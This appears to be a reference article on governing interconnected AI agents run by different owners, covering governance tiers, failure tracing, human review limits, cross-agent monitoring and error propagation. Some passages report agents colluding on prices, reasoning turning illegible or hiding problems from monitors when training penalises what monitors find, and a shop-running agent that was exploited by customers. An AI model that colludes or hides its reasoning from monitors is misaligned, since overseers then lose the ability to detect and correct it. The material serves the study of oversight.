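# Regulating systems-of-systems: governing what passes between interconnected autonomous systems

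## What a system-of-systems is and how its parts affect each other

A system-of-systems is a set of systems that separate parties run and manage independently but that affect one another's behaviour. The Internet is an example, because many organisations operate their own networks and depend on one another to carry traffic. The term comes from systems engineering, the design of large technical projects, and for decades it mostly described defence and transport networks. It now also fits a growing use of artificial intelligence, in which some companies' AI agents deal with agents that belong to other companies. An AI agent is a system that plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. When a retailer's agent buys from a supplier's agent, neither company can inspect the other's agent, and a rule about how one agent must behave does not cover what may pass between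 the two. Regulating a system-of-systems therefore largely means governing the information, requests and actions that cross from one system to another.

### Two tests and three further traits

The phrase "system of systems" distinguishes very little on its own. Formally, every personal computer is one, because its disk drive, monitor and processor are also systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, made this point and proposed two tests to narrow the term. The first, operational independence, requires that each component system can still do useful work on its own if the whole is taken apart. The second, managerial independence, requires that the component systems actually run separately, with owners who acquire them separately and maintain them for their own purposes.

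A missile fails both tests, since its motor and its sensor are useless apart. A network of radars, missile batteries and command posts passes if the elements can and do operate independently. Some cases fall in between, and Maier's example was the International Space Station, then still in development. Different national agencies built its components largely independently, but most components could do little alone, and none of the others could fly without one Russian component. The organisation in charge had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all.

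Many accounts add three traits: geographic distribution (the parts are far apart), emergent behaviour (the whole does things that no part does alone) and evolutionary development (owners keep adding, removing and changing parts, so the whole is never finished). *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, credits all five to Maier's 1998 paper, as characteristics and "not criteria". The 1998 paper contains no such list. It mentions the three traits in passing and argues against using distribution as a test, because an air defence system under one strong command poses the same design problem whether it fits on a single ship or covers hundreds of square miles. The list seems to come from a 1996 conference version, which *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* gives as its source. The point about distribution matters quite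 a lot for AI agents, because five agents may run in the same data centre and still answer to five owners.

### Four kinds, by who can give orders

Maier divided systems-of-systems by how they are controlled. In a directed one, a central manager runs the whole for a specific purpose, and the components normally serve that purpose, although they could operate alone. An autonomous example would be a logistics company's warehouse robots, delivery drones and stock-ordering agents all taking jobs from one planner.

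A collaborative system-of-systems has agreed purposes and may have a central body, but that body cannot compel anyone. Maier's example was the Internet, whose standards organisation publishes protocols but cannot enforce them. Self-driving fleets from several carmakers would be another example if they exchanged hazard warnings in an agreed format.

A virtual system-of-systems has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples were national economies and the World Wide Web. The pricing programs of competing online shops also fit, since each reacts to the others' prices and together they produce a price level that nobody chose.

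Ten years later Dahmann and Baldwin (2008), in *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems*, found that the American military's own cases fitted none of these types well. They had objectives, a manager and funding for the whole, as in a directed system, but the component systems kept their own managers, funding and authority. Dahmann and Baldwin called this fourth type "acknowledged". A port might work this way if it appointed someone to coordinate automated traffic while the terminal operators kept control of their cranes and the haulage firms kept control of their driverless trucks. Such a manager influences more than directs and, as Dahmann and Baldwin warned, may not know about every system that affects the result.

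Putting a system in the wrong class causes practical problems. The designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require a component to act against its own advantage. This is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. Maier argued that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe and count on cooperation across administrative lines that is not reliable. Real systems also mix the classes and change from one to another over time. The Internet, for example, began as a directed project of a US defence agency.

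### Agents, links and gates

The vocabulary for AI agents is newer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus two layers of software. One layer turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, and the other gives the model tools, memory and services. Under this definition, a system without a loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent.

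A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Every link depends on a shared medium, such as a network, protocol, file store or market. A boundary is where one owner's power to inspect and control ends. Reid and colleagues treat the boundaries a link crosses as the central variable for governance, and sort deployments into three tiers accordingly.

A gate is a point on a link where a rule decides whether something passes, is changed, is held or is blocked. The idea is older than AI agents. On the Internet as Maier described it, the main means of enforcement was effectively a gate, since the large service providers could refuse to carry traffic that broke the rules. He also argued for focusing on the interfaces between components, because they are all that a designer of the whole can still shape when the components are highly independent, and because the greatest dangers lie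 there.

We use one example throughout. A retailer has a purchasing agent that keeps its shelves stocked. Two competing suppliers each have a sales agent. A carrier has a booking agent that sells space on its trucks, and a bank has a payment agent that moves money on its customers' instructions. Each of the five agents has a different owner. To restock, the purchasing agent asks both sales agents for a quote and orders from one of them. That supplier's agent then books space on a truck. When the goods arrive, the purchasing agent tells the payment agent to pay.

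| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Each sales agent | Requests for quotations, orders, the delivery address |
| Each sales agent | Purchasing agent | Prices, stock levels, delivery dates, invoices with account details |
| Each sales agent | Booking agent | Requests for a truck, with weight, pick-up point and destination |
| Booking agent | Each sales agent | Free slots, freight prices, booking confirmations |
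| Booking agent | Purchasing agent | Tracking updates, proof of delivery |
| Purchasing agent | Payment agent | Instructions to pay a given sum to a given account |
| Payment agent | Purchasing agent | Confirmations, refusals, the account balance |
| Payment agent | Each sales agent | Notices that money has arrived |

The set passes both of Maier's tests. The carrier has other shippers, the bank has other customers, and each agent would keep working if the retailer closed. The set is a collaborative system-of-systems if all five owners have joined a marketplace and accepted its rules, and close to a virtual one if the agents found each other on the open web.

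### How one agent affects another

Messages are the most visible channel. A message may be free text or a structured call with fixed fields, and it changes the information the receiving agent acts on. If a sales agent sends a wrong delivery date, the purchasing agent plans around the wrong date.

Agents can affect each other through a shared store, such as a file, a calendar or a database, without addressing each other. One agent writes to the store, and another reads it an hour or a month later. Suppose the retailer, the suppliers and the carrier keep a common delivery record. An entry by the booking agent then reaches every agent that consults the record, including some that the booking agent's owner never thought of. Developers build this channel on purpose. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners from September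 2024 to September 2025 and found shared context and shared memory among the recurring designs, along with message queues and supervisor agents that hand out tasks.

A request to act is also sent as a message, but it leads the receiving agent to use powers that the sender lacks. The purchasing agent cannot move money itself, but the payment agent makes transfers on its instructions. Someone who could only forge messages to the payment agent might therefore obtain a payment without accessing the bank's systems.

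The fourth channel is the common environment. The two suppliers' sales agents in the example send each other no messages, so inspecting messages would not reveal how they affect each other. But each can see the other's listed prices, and when one lowers its price the other may respond. They also compete for trucks. If the first supplier's agent books the last free slot on Friday, the second supplier's agent has to quote a later delivery.

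Agents can also fail together when no influence passes between them. If both sales agents run on the same language model, or both suppliers bought them from the same vendor, any flaw in the product is in both agents from the start. Reid and colleagues note that copies made from one specification can repeat the same flaw across a whole population, which has no equivalent in a workforce of employees who think independently. There is reason to think that such sharing is common. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production*, and 70% of the production agents in their study used off-the-shelf models without retraining, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). A shared model carries no messages between agents, so gates on the links between them don't remove the dependency. The section on errors covers how a shared model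 produces shared errors.

The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents can affect *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links. Five agents have 5 × 4 = 20 possible links and fifty have 50 × 49 = 2,450, so ten times the agents gives more than 120 times the links. In the example, the messages in the table use 13 of the 20. The suppliers send each other no messages but affect each other through prices and truck space, so at least 15 links are active, two more than a diagram of the messages would show. Agents can also affect each other through intermediaries. Five agents allow 60 routes from one agent through a second to a third, and fifty allow 117,600.

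### How common such systems are in 2026

Reid and colleagues found that companies in mid-2026 had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. They consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and had yet to see an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Coding agents were the main exception, since commercial products launch helper agents that work on parts of a task in parallel. Office agents that serve different employees may also interact, without anyone planning it, through shared documents and calendars. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, though usually in a single handoff and often with only one agent active at a time. The evidence for these findings is narrow, as the report thanks ten people for advice on industry practice.

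Under Maier's tests, a helper that a coding agent starts for one job and then shuts down is part of a single system, because it has no purpose of its own and no separate manager. Most figures on "multi-agent" deployment mix such cases with real systems-of-systems.

Surveys suggest more coordination than the Australian consultations did. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that Deloitte questioned 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June. Some 15% had reached scaled, orchestrated multi-agent deployment, 43% were expanding their use of agents and 42% were still testing small numbers. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey probably left out companies with no agents, and 15% would then overstate the figure for American business as a whole. The figures are also self-reported. NDTV's *Firms Bet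 Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* summarises a McKinsey survey of August 2026, in which about 40% of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more used agents at scale, compared with 22% of smaller ones, but this is little evidence of whether the agents are linked.

Use of multi-agent systems may be growing fast. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites a figure from the software company Databricks that its customers' multi-agent workflows rose by 327% in four months. Databricks has a stake in the trend, and the figure comes without a starting level, so the growth could have started from a very small base.

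The most recent account, *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), was written for the OECD and dates from late September. It draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. It defines agentic AI as systems of several coordinated agents and describes it as moving rapidly beyond pilot projects. This is in tension with the Australian finding of a month earlier. The difference may come from the sample, which included leading AI developers, or from the definition, which assumes coordination. None of the 25 organisations gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many had them stop at set points for human approval.

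None of these sources counts links between agents with different owners, so they don't show how many arrangements like the retailer's exist, but that doesn't mean there are none. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' personal agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services, some of which are agents themselves. Engineers call systems-of-systems that come about in this way "accidental", a term SEBoK records for sets that people recognise only once they have become significant.

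## How oversight of many systems differs from oversight of one

An AI agent inside one company usually has one owner who answers for it, one log of what it did, one set of permissions limiting what it can reach, one round of testing that covers the whole system, and one switch that stops it. None of these is perfect, but each gives the person overseeing the agent somewhere to start when something goes wrong. The retailer's arrangement has five of each, and the retailer controls only one of each.

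Much regulation assumes the simpler case of a single system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes an AI system has clear limits at deployment, fairly stable risks, and responsibilities that divide neatly between defined roles. Dividing responsibility is hard even for a single agent, because several companies may have helped to build it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the weaknesses. When agents with different owners interact, each has its own chain of suppliers.

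### Three tiers, and who can act at each

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The retailer's arrangement would fit if a single group owned all five companies and ran their agents centrally. With federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted, as when the five owners join one marketplace. In an open environment, agents interact with no common authority over them, as when the purchasing agent finds an unknown supplier's agent on the web.

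| What the overseer of one agent has | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Still true | Several owners with common rules | Several owners, some of them unknown |
| One log | Several logs, which the owner can join | One log per owner; the rules can require sharing | No duty to keep or share a log |
| One set of permissions | The owner sets them all | Each owner sets those of its own agent | Nobody can check a stranger's |
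| One test | The owner can test the whole set | No owner can test the whole set alone | The other agents are unknown in advance |
| One switch | The owner can stop every agent | Each owner can stop its own; a marketplace can suspend a participant | Each owner can stop only its own |
| Who can act | The owner | The owners and whoever runs the common rules | Each owner for its own agent; anything more needs voluntary cooperation |

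Under singular governance, the owner can still do everything the overseer of one agent can do, but it takes more work. The record of a single order is spread across several logs, which the owner has to join. Testing each agent separately misses what happens between them. Permissions and shutdown also become harder to manage once agents start their own helper agents, as a later section explains.

Under federated governance, the marketplace shares the work of oversight. Its agreement sets out the participants' obligations and how they settle disputes, and its infrastructure includes message formats and identity checks. The marketplace could refuse an invoice in the wrong format or suspend a seller, but it could look inside a supplier's agent and correct the fault only if the agreement gave it that right.

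According to Reid and colleagues, an owner whose agent operates in an open environment has two main options. The owner can limit what the agent is able to do and treat every counterparty as potentially hostile, or give the agent more freedom and rely on voluntary standards and on public services such as identity registries. Reid and colleagues call the second option polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate in the same domain. The standards partly exist, but the services are mostly immature.

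A company can misjudge which governance tier its system falls under. Suppose the first supplier built its sales agent for human buyers and tested it with them. The supplier might consider the system to be under singular governance, since it owns the only agent. Once the retailer replaces its human buyer with a purchasing agent, the supplier is dealing with an agent it does not control, even though its own agent has not changed.

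In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead sort the failures into three types, which Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Roughly, agents miscoordinate when they fail to work together despite a shared aim, conflict when their aims differ, and collude when they cooperate in ways that harm others. These types fit the tiers reasonably well. Miscoordination can occur at all three, while Reid and colleagues introduce bad-faith bargaining and collusion at the federated tier, where owners' interests diverge. But the type of failure doesn't determine who can fix it. If a sales agent and a booking agent read "delivery date" differently, a common owner can change the format, whereas two separate owners have to agree on one.

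The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, greatly expanded its treatment of agents, according to Reid and colleagues. It found that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents add further risks. These findings support the concern behind the tiers, but not necessarily the way the tiers are divided.

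### Tracing the cause of a failure

Suppose the retailer pays an invoice and the money goes to the wrong account. The first supplier's agent sent the invoice, the purchasing agent passed on the account number, and the payment agent made the transfer. Someone has to find out which agent caused the loss and which owner is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search for a cause can fail: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but nobody can identify the decisive step, or there was no decisive step.

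Failures are harder to trace when records are incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 220 failed runs from three agent systems, in each of which experts marked the responsible component and the decisive step. An automated investigator with the full record, including the instructions and messages each component received, identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed those inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy on the step to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues also estimated that at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older collection could not be traced reliably, because the collection had kept only the agents' outputs.

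The retailer has roughly this output-only view of the other four agents. It sees the invoice but not what the supplier's agent read before writing it. The experiment did not involve separate owners, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall across a real ownership boundary. In the tests above, the investigator also already knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, an investigator with full records identified the right component 59.1% of the time and the right step 26.1% of the time.

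Full records still leave the second problem. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the older collection, the Who&When benchmark. It found that language models were better at naming the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they worked through the log piece by piece. Newer models are better at both but remain unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the benchmark's longer transcripts, which average 29 steps. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the agent, at 82.14%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the step, at 39.29%. All the percentages for these transcripts are multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 transcripts, and 39.29% would mean 11 correct answers. A difference of one or two answers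 between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The gap between agent and step scores is more dependable, since *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found it with every method it compared.

Part of this gap arises because a transcript usually has more steps than agents. If an agent acts ten times, an investigator can pick the wrong one of its actions and still name the right agent. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide which company should look into a failure, but the owner usually needs to know the step to repair the fault.

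Some evidence suggests that models detect more than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of smaller models as they read a transcript. On short transcripts, the classifier for one model found the right step 47.62% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.29% of the time. This is promising, but on long transcripts no classifier got above 28.57%, and Opus 4.8 did better than that by just answering the question.

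Which step counts as decisive also depends on the definition. Zheng and colleagues choose the earliest error that led to the failure. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which the failure became inevitable, so if a later agent was supposed to check for such errors and missed this one, they blame the checker. Suppose the supplier's agent did write the wrong account number, and the retailer's purchasing agent was supposed to compare it with the number on file. The supplier is at fault under the first definition and the retailer under the second. Owners would need to agree on a definition before any loss occurs. Even experts using the same definition disagree to some extent. In the first round of labelling for Chen and colleagues, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

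Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose Friday's trucks are filling up. Both sales agents book a slot early as a precaution, other shippers' agents do the same, and the booking agent accepts them all. The carrier's trucks are then fully booked but half empty, and the retailer's shelves stay bare. Each booking was reasonable, so even a perfect log would reveal no mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to roles in advance. The carrier, for example, would answer for how it allocates space even when nobody made an identifiable mistake. A separate section covers how the law assigns liability.

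For the cases that records can solve, the remedy is a set of logs that the owners can join. It needs four elements:

- Every running copy of an agent has its own lasting identity, which leads back to an accountable owner.
- Each owner records what its agents received, decided and sent.
- Each owner signs its part of the record, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.
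- The parts go into a shared log that reveals any later change.

In the invoice case, the supplier's signed record might show that its agent sent an account number ending in 12, while the retailer's shows that the purchasing agent received one ending in 47. Then either the number changed on the link between them or one of the records is wrong. If both records show 47, the number was already wrong when it left the supplier. Without joined logs, the retailer can only offer its own account against the supplier's. A signature commits a record's owner to one version of events, which makes the story harder to change later, but it doesn't prove that the recorded event happened.

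Lasting identities are the hardest element to supply in an open environment. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but nobody can compel people who run agents on their own computers to obtain one. Reid and colleagues compare these identities with the certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. Those certificates became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically, but no such issuer exists for agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

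### How much people can review

Having a person check what the agents send each other is the obvious safeguard, but one reviewer may not be able to keep up. If each of the 20 possible links between the five agents carries 30 messages an hour, the agents send 600 messages an hour. A reviewer who takes one minute per message can check 60 an hour, so full review would take ten people working without a break. A single reviewer would fall behind by 540 messages an hour and, after an eight-hour day, would have a backlog of 4,320 messages, or 72 hours of work.

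The retailer's arrangement uses 13 of the 20 links for messages, which lowers the total to 390 an hour, still more than six reviewers could clear. The retailer could read at most 210 of those messages an hour, however many people it hired, because only seven of the 13 links start or end at the purchasing agent. Fifty agents using all 2,450 links would produce 73,500 messages an hour and need 1,225 reviewers.

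Overloading a reviewer does more harm than one would calculate from the workload alone, because messages are still approved without real review. Reid and colleagues, drawing on research into automation going back to 1997, describe how people start to trust the machine's output too much, tire of repeated requests and approve by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Reed and colleagues likewise see a clear risk that people will rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions. The organisation may not notice, since the queue is moving and every message has an approval.

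The first remedy is for the owner to limit how many items a person reviews in an hour to the number they can review properly. The owner also tracks how long items have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule an agent. When more items arrive than the limit allows, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The limit makes the system slower, and speed is much of the reason for using agents, so owners will be tempted to set it too high.

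Triage makes the limit easier to meet. Automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, such as a request for a quotation, and people review actions that are large, unusual or hard to undo, such as the first payment to a new account. The rules would have to settle 90% of messages to reduce 600 an hour to the 60 that one reviewer can clear. Since reviewers need breaks and time for difficult cases, 95% would be more realistic, leaving 30 messages an hour with up to two minutes for each.

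This shifts much of the risk to whatever does the sorting. Fixed rules can miss an unfamiliar problem. An AI model may be more flexible, but Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervising model built in the same way as the agents it monitors can share their faults, and that several supervisors can converge on the same wrong judgement. They recommend different sources of oversight and a clear separation of authority between supervisors. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, so it doesn't show how much such variety would help.

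The owner can test whether the reviewers are still paying attention by inserting messages it knows to be wrong (seeded errors) and counting how many they catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to insert. The owner also has to remove the false messages before an agent acts on them, or the test could cause a wrong payment.

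Reviewers also have to understand the decision behind a message, which may be spread over several agents and a dozen handoffs even when the message itself is clear. A summary in a fixed format at each handoff can help if it gives the sender, the receiver, the task and the reason. A map of which agents exchanged information also helps. Owners can test a reviewer's understanding by choosing a finished order and asking the reviewer to reconstruct what happened and identify where somebody could have intervened.

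Many models write out their reasoning before acting. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not match what drove the action, and it may become harder to read. Reid and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for its model Fable 5 discussed a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance. Punishing an agent for what a monitor finds in its reasoning can make this worse, because training may then favour reasoning that hides the problem. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training.

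### Monitoring of the whole

Careful review of every agent can miss a pattern that exists only across agents. If two suppliers' agents raise their prices by 2% within a minute of each other every Monday, each supplier's log shows only an ordinary price change. Monitoring the whole system means looking across agents for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another, or many agents making the same choice at once.

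The spread of an error can also serve as a warning. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half of the agents, and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour. If a wrong delivery date reached three of the five agents in 40 seconds, the marketplace's operator could estimate roughly how quickly any automatic block had to work. These measures are still proposals, and it is unclear what values should trigger an alarm.

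An owner of all the agents can set up this monitoring alone. Under federated governance, the marketplace is better placed than any participant to do it, but it needs the participants' data, so it must make sharing a condition of membership. Reid and colleagues also suggest requiring members to report incidents to one another, since a fault that starts at one company may only become visible at another. In an open environment, no platform connects the agents, so nobody can observe the whole system. Methods for combining partial data from volunteers are at an early stage.

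One objection to shared monitoring is privacy. The messages in the example include delivery addresses, which could be customers' homes if a supplier ships to them directly. A central monitor would gather information that no participant had previously held in one place, and would add a new link through which that information could leak. Reid and colleagues describe a wider form of this tension, in which agents have to share context to coordinate, but private data escapes through the same channels.

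Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. The retailer doesn't want its suppliers to know how urgently it needs stock, and neither supplier wants the other to see its discounts. If monitoring data reached competitors, a system meant to detect collusion could make it easier. Reed and colleagues consider commercial confidentiality the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays inside individual companies in the AI supply chain, but they did not measure this. Companies also keep quiet because they fear for their reputation, and according to Reid and colleagues, the failures that companies find internally and never publish would teach others the most.

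These objections limit how much a monitor should collect, but they don't rule out monitoring. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. A marketplace could similarly collect the time and size of each price change without collecting the contracts behind it. For signed logs, an owner could give the marketplace a short code computed from each record and reveal the record itself only in a dispute. If anyone had altered the record, the code would no longer match. But a monitor with only times and totals cannot spot a misleading sentence in an otherwise normal message. Participants would have to decide which failures are serious enough to justify sharing more.

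### Testing agents together

Agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from the other supplier if no delivery confirmation arrives within four hours, while the booking agent sends its confirmations once a day to avoid mistakes. Both rules are sensible, and both agents pass their own tests. Together they produce double orders almost every day, although neither agent has broken a rule. Confidentiality can fail in a similar way, and a later section gives the formal result on joining secure systems.

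The double orders would show up only in a test that ran both agents long enough. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also inject faults at the points where agents meet. In the example, they might take the payment agent offline, delay the booking agent's replies, damage an invoice or have the two agents report contradictory stock levels. They would then measure whether the agents together contained the fault, made it worse or recovered from it.

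The number of test runs needed rises quickly. If each of the five agents can either work normally or have one of four faults, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Agents don't always behave the same way from the same starting point, so each combination needs repeated runs. Twenty runs of each would make 62,500. Testing no more than two faults at a time reduces this to 181 combinations and 3,620 runs, but misses any failure that needs three or more faults. Testers also need about 3,000 runs without seeing a particular failure to be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 1,000 runs.

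When agents have different owners, joint testing is limited by access as well as cost. The retailer cannot copy the bank's agent into its own test environment. The marketplace could provide a shared environment and require every member to test its real agent there with the others. Where this isn't possible, the retailer can build imitations of the other agents, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how those agents work. Owners may also be reluctant to join shared tests because, like monitoring, the tests could expose their negotiating strategies.

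Tests can still be unrealistic even when everyone cooperates. Anthropic twice had its model Claude run a vending machine as a small business. The second round used improved models, better oversight tools and another agent as chief executive, and results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The customers in both places were people, so this wasn't a test of separately owned agents. It still shows that good results in one setting may not carry over to another where others try harder to exploit the system.

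Tests in open environments have two further limits. A counterparty with a reason to hide an ability may not show it during a test, and no number of tests can prove it lacks the ability. The environment also changes, so a booking agent tested against a handful of others may face dozens six months later, all competing for the same slots. Owners can repeat their tests and watch for changes in their own agent's behaviour, but nobody can test against every agent it might meet.

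### Whether companies already know how to do this

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Companies have long relied on many people who make mistakes, misunderstand one another and sometimes cheat. They also trade with other companies whose staff they can't inspect. If these arrangements work well enough for people, new ones may seem unnecessary for agents.

Much of existing practice carries over. A company can separate duties, so that the agent that approves an invoice cannot also change the account number on file. It can limit each agent to what its job requires, keep records for auditors, and check suppliers before dealing with them, however efficient their sales agents are. Reid and colleagues recommend extending these practices to agents instead of reinventing them.

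The comparison fails first on speed. If a payment agent makes one wrong transfer every second and a person takes five minutes to respond, the agent will have made 300 wrong transfers by then. Sending doubtful cases up to a manager works only if the work waits for the answer. Some limits on agents therefore have to be automatic, such as a gate that holds payments once they pass a set total.

Overseeing many systems also differs because identical copies share flaws. Suppose 100 clerks each get 1% of cases wrong, independently of one another. On average, one clerk gets a given case wrong, and a colleague can catch the mistake. If 100 copies of an agent share a flaw that affects 1% of cases, all 100 get those cases wrong. The average error rate is the same, but no other copy can catch the mistake. Separating duties between two copies therefore gives much less protection than separating them between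 two people, unless the copies run on different models or a fixed rule does the checking.

Sanctions also work differently. The threat of dismissal deters an employee but not an agent, whose identity may last only as long as its task. The owner still has money and a reputation to lose, so fines, lost business or exclusion from a marketplace can push it to fix or withdraw the agent. These penalties work only if others can link the agent to its owner, which they often can't in an open environment. They also work more slowly than deterring the agent directly would, since the owner may learn about the problem only after the harm.

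Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, argue that agents are less predictable than employees. An agent can confuse correlation with cause, may accept risks that its user would refuse, and cannot give a reliable account of why it acted. People also misjudge risks and explain themselves badly, so the difference is partly one of degree. But managers have far more experience judging people than judging agents.

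The sceptic's case is therefore strongest under singular governance, where a company can adapt its existing procedures and enforce them on every agent. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating a new agent like an apprentice and widening its duties as evidence of good performance builds up. They add that, unlike an apprentice, an agent cannot answer for its mistakes, so a person or organisation has to answer for each agent from the start.

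## Errors that grow as they pass from system to system

A mistake by an agent working alone usually spoils one task, but if other agents build on its output, the mistake can reach companies that cannot see where it began, and its consequences often grow at each step. This can happen even if every owner is honest, because an agent can misread a handoff, accept a wrong result from an earlier agent, settle on the same wrong answer as its peers, or rely on a shared record that has become inaccurate. A later section covers malicious instructions, which travel along the same links.

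### Misread handoffs

Suppose the purchasing agent writes to the first supplier's agent, "Same order as last time, needed by Friday." The retailer wants 200 cases on its shelves on Friday. The supplier's agent looks up the latest order, which was a top-up of 20 cases, and takes Friday as the day the truck should leave. It confirms, and the purchasing agent marks the restocking as finished. On Monday, 20 cases arrive. The message was accurate but didn't state the quantity or whether Friday was the shipping or delivery date, and the supplier's agent made a plausible guess about each instead of asking.

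Reid and colleagues attribute much of this to free text, which lets agents leave out information the receiver needs. They quote GitHub's engineers, who put such failures down to "missing structure, not model capability". They also cite an estimate that miscoordination between agents accounts for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types and used them to label 1,642 records of runs. The 2025 failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but other researchers still use the types.

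The 14 types fit the retailer's arrangement only partly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that they come from agents that share one coordinator and one workspace. Some, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Others, such as acting on an unchecked confirmation, get worse across a boundary. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from the software site GitHub and found that 63% belonged to categories with no counterpart among the 14, although the older list distinguishes coordination failures more finely. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a developer also can't predict from a system's design which of the 14 types will occur in it.

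### Wrong results that later agents accept

A message can also be clear but wrong, and the error can spread even when every later step is correct given its input. Suppose the supplier's agent records the weight of a case as 12 kg when it is 21 kg. The booking agent multiplies by 200 cases, gets 2,400 kg and reserves a truck that carries 2,500 kg. The real load is 4,200 kg, so the driver takes 119 cases and leaves 81 behind. The shelves run out early and sales fall. If the purchasing agent forecasts demand from that week's sales, it orders too little the following week.

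If each of five stages in a chain errs 2% of the time, all five are right with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so the chain fails 9.6% of the time. A chain of ten such stages fails 18.3% of the time. These figures assume the stages err independently, nobody checks their output, and any error spoils the result.

Checks lower the total. Let *e* be the average number of new errors a stage adds, and let *c* be the probability that a stage catches an error in the work it receives. An error from the last of *k* stages faces no further check and always survives. One from the stage before faces one check and survives with probability 1 − *c*, one from the stage before that survives with probability (1 − *c*)², and so on back to the first stage, whose errors face *k* − 1 checks. Adding these up gives the expected number of surviving errors:

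*e*[1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … + (1 − *c*)ᵏ⁻¹] = *e*(1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ)/*c*

With *e* = 0.02, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that a stage catches an error | Surviving errors, 5 stages | Surviving errors, 20 stages | Limit for a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.400 | None |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.176 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

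The 0.100 is slightly more than 9.6% because it counts errors, and one run can contain two. With any checking, the total levels off at *e*/*c* as the chain grows.

In this formula, an error is first checked at the stage after it occurs. If each stage also checks its own output before passing it on, at the same catch rate, every error gets one more check and the total is multiplied by 1 − *c*. For five stages and a 50% catch rate, the total falls from 0.039 to 0.019.

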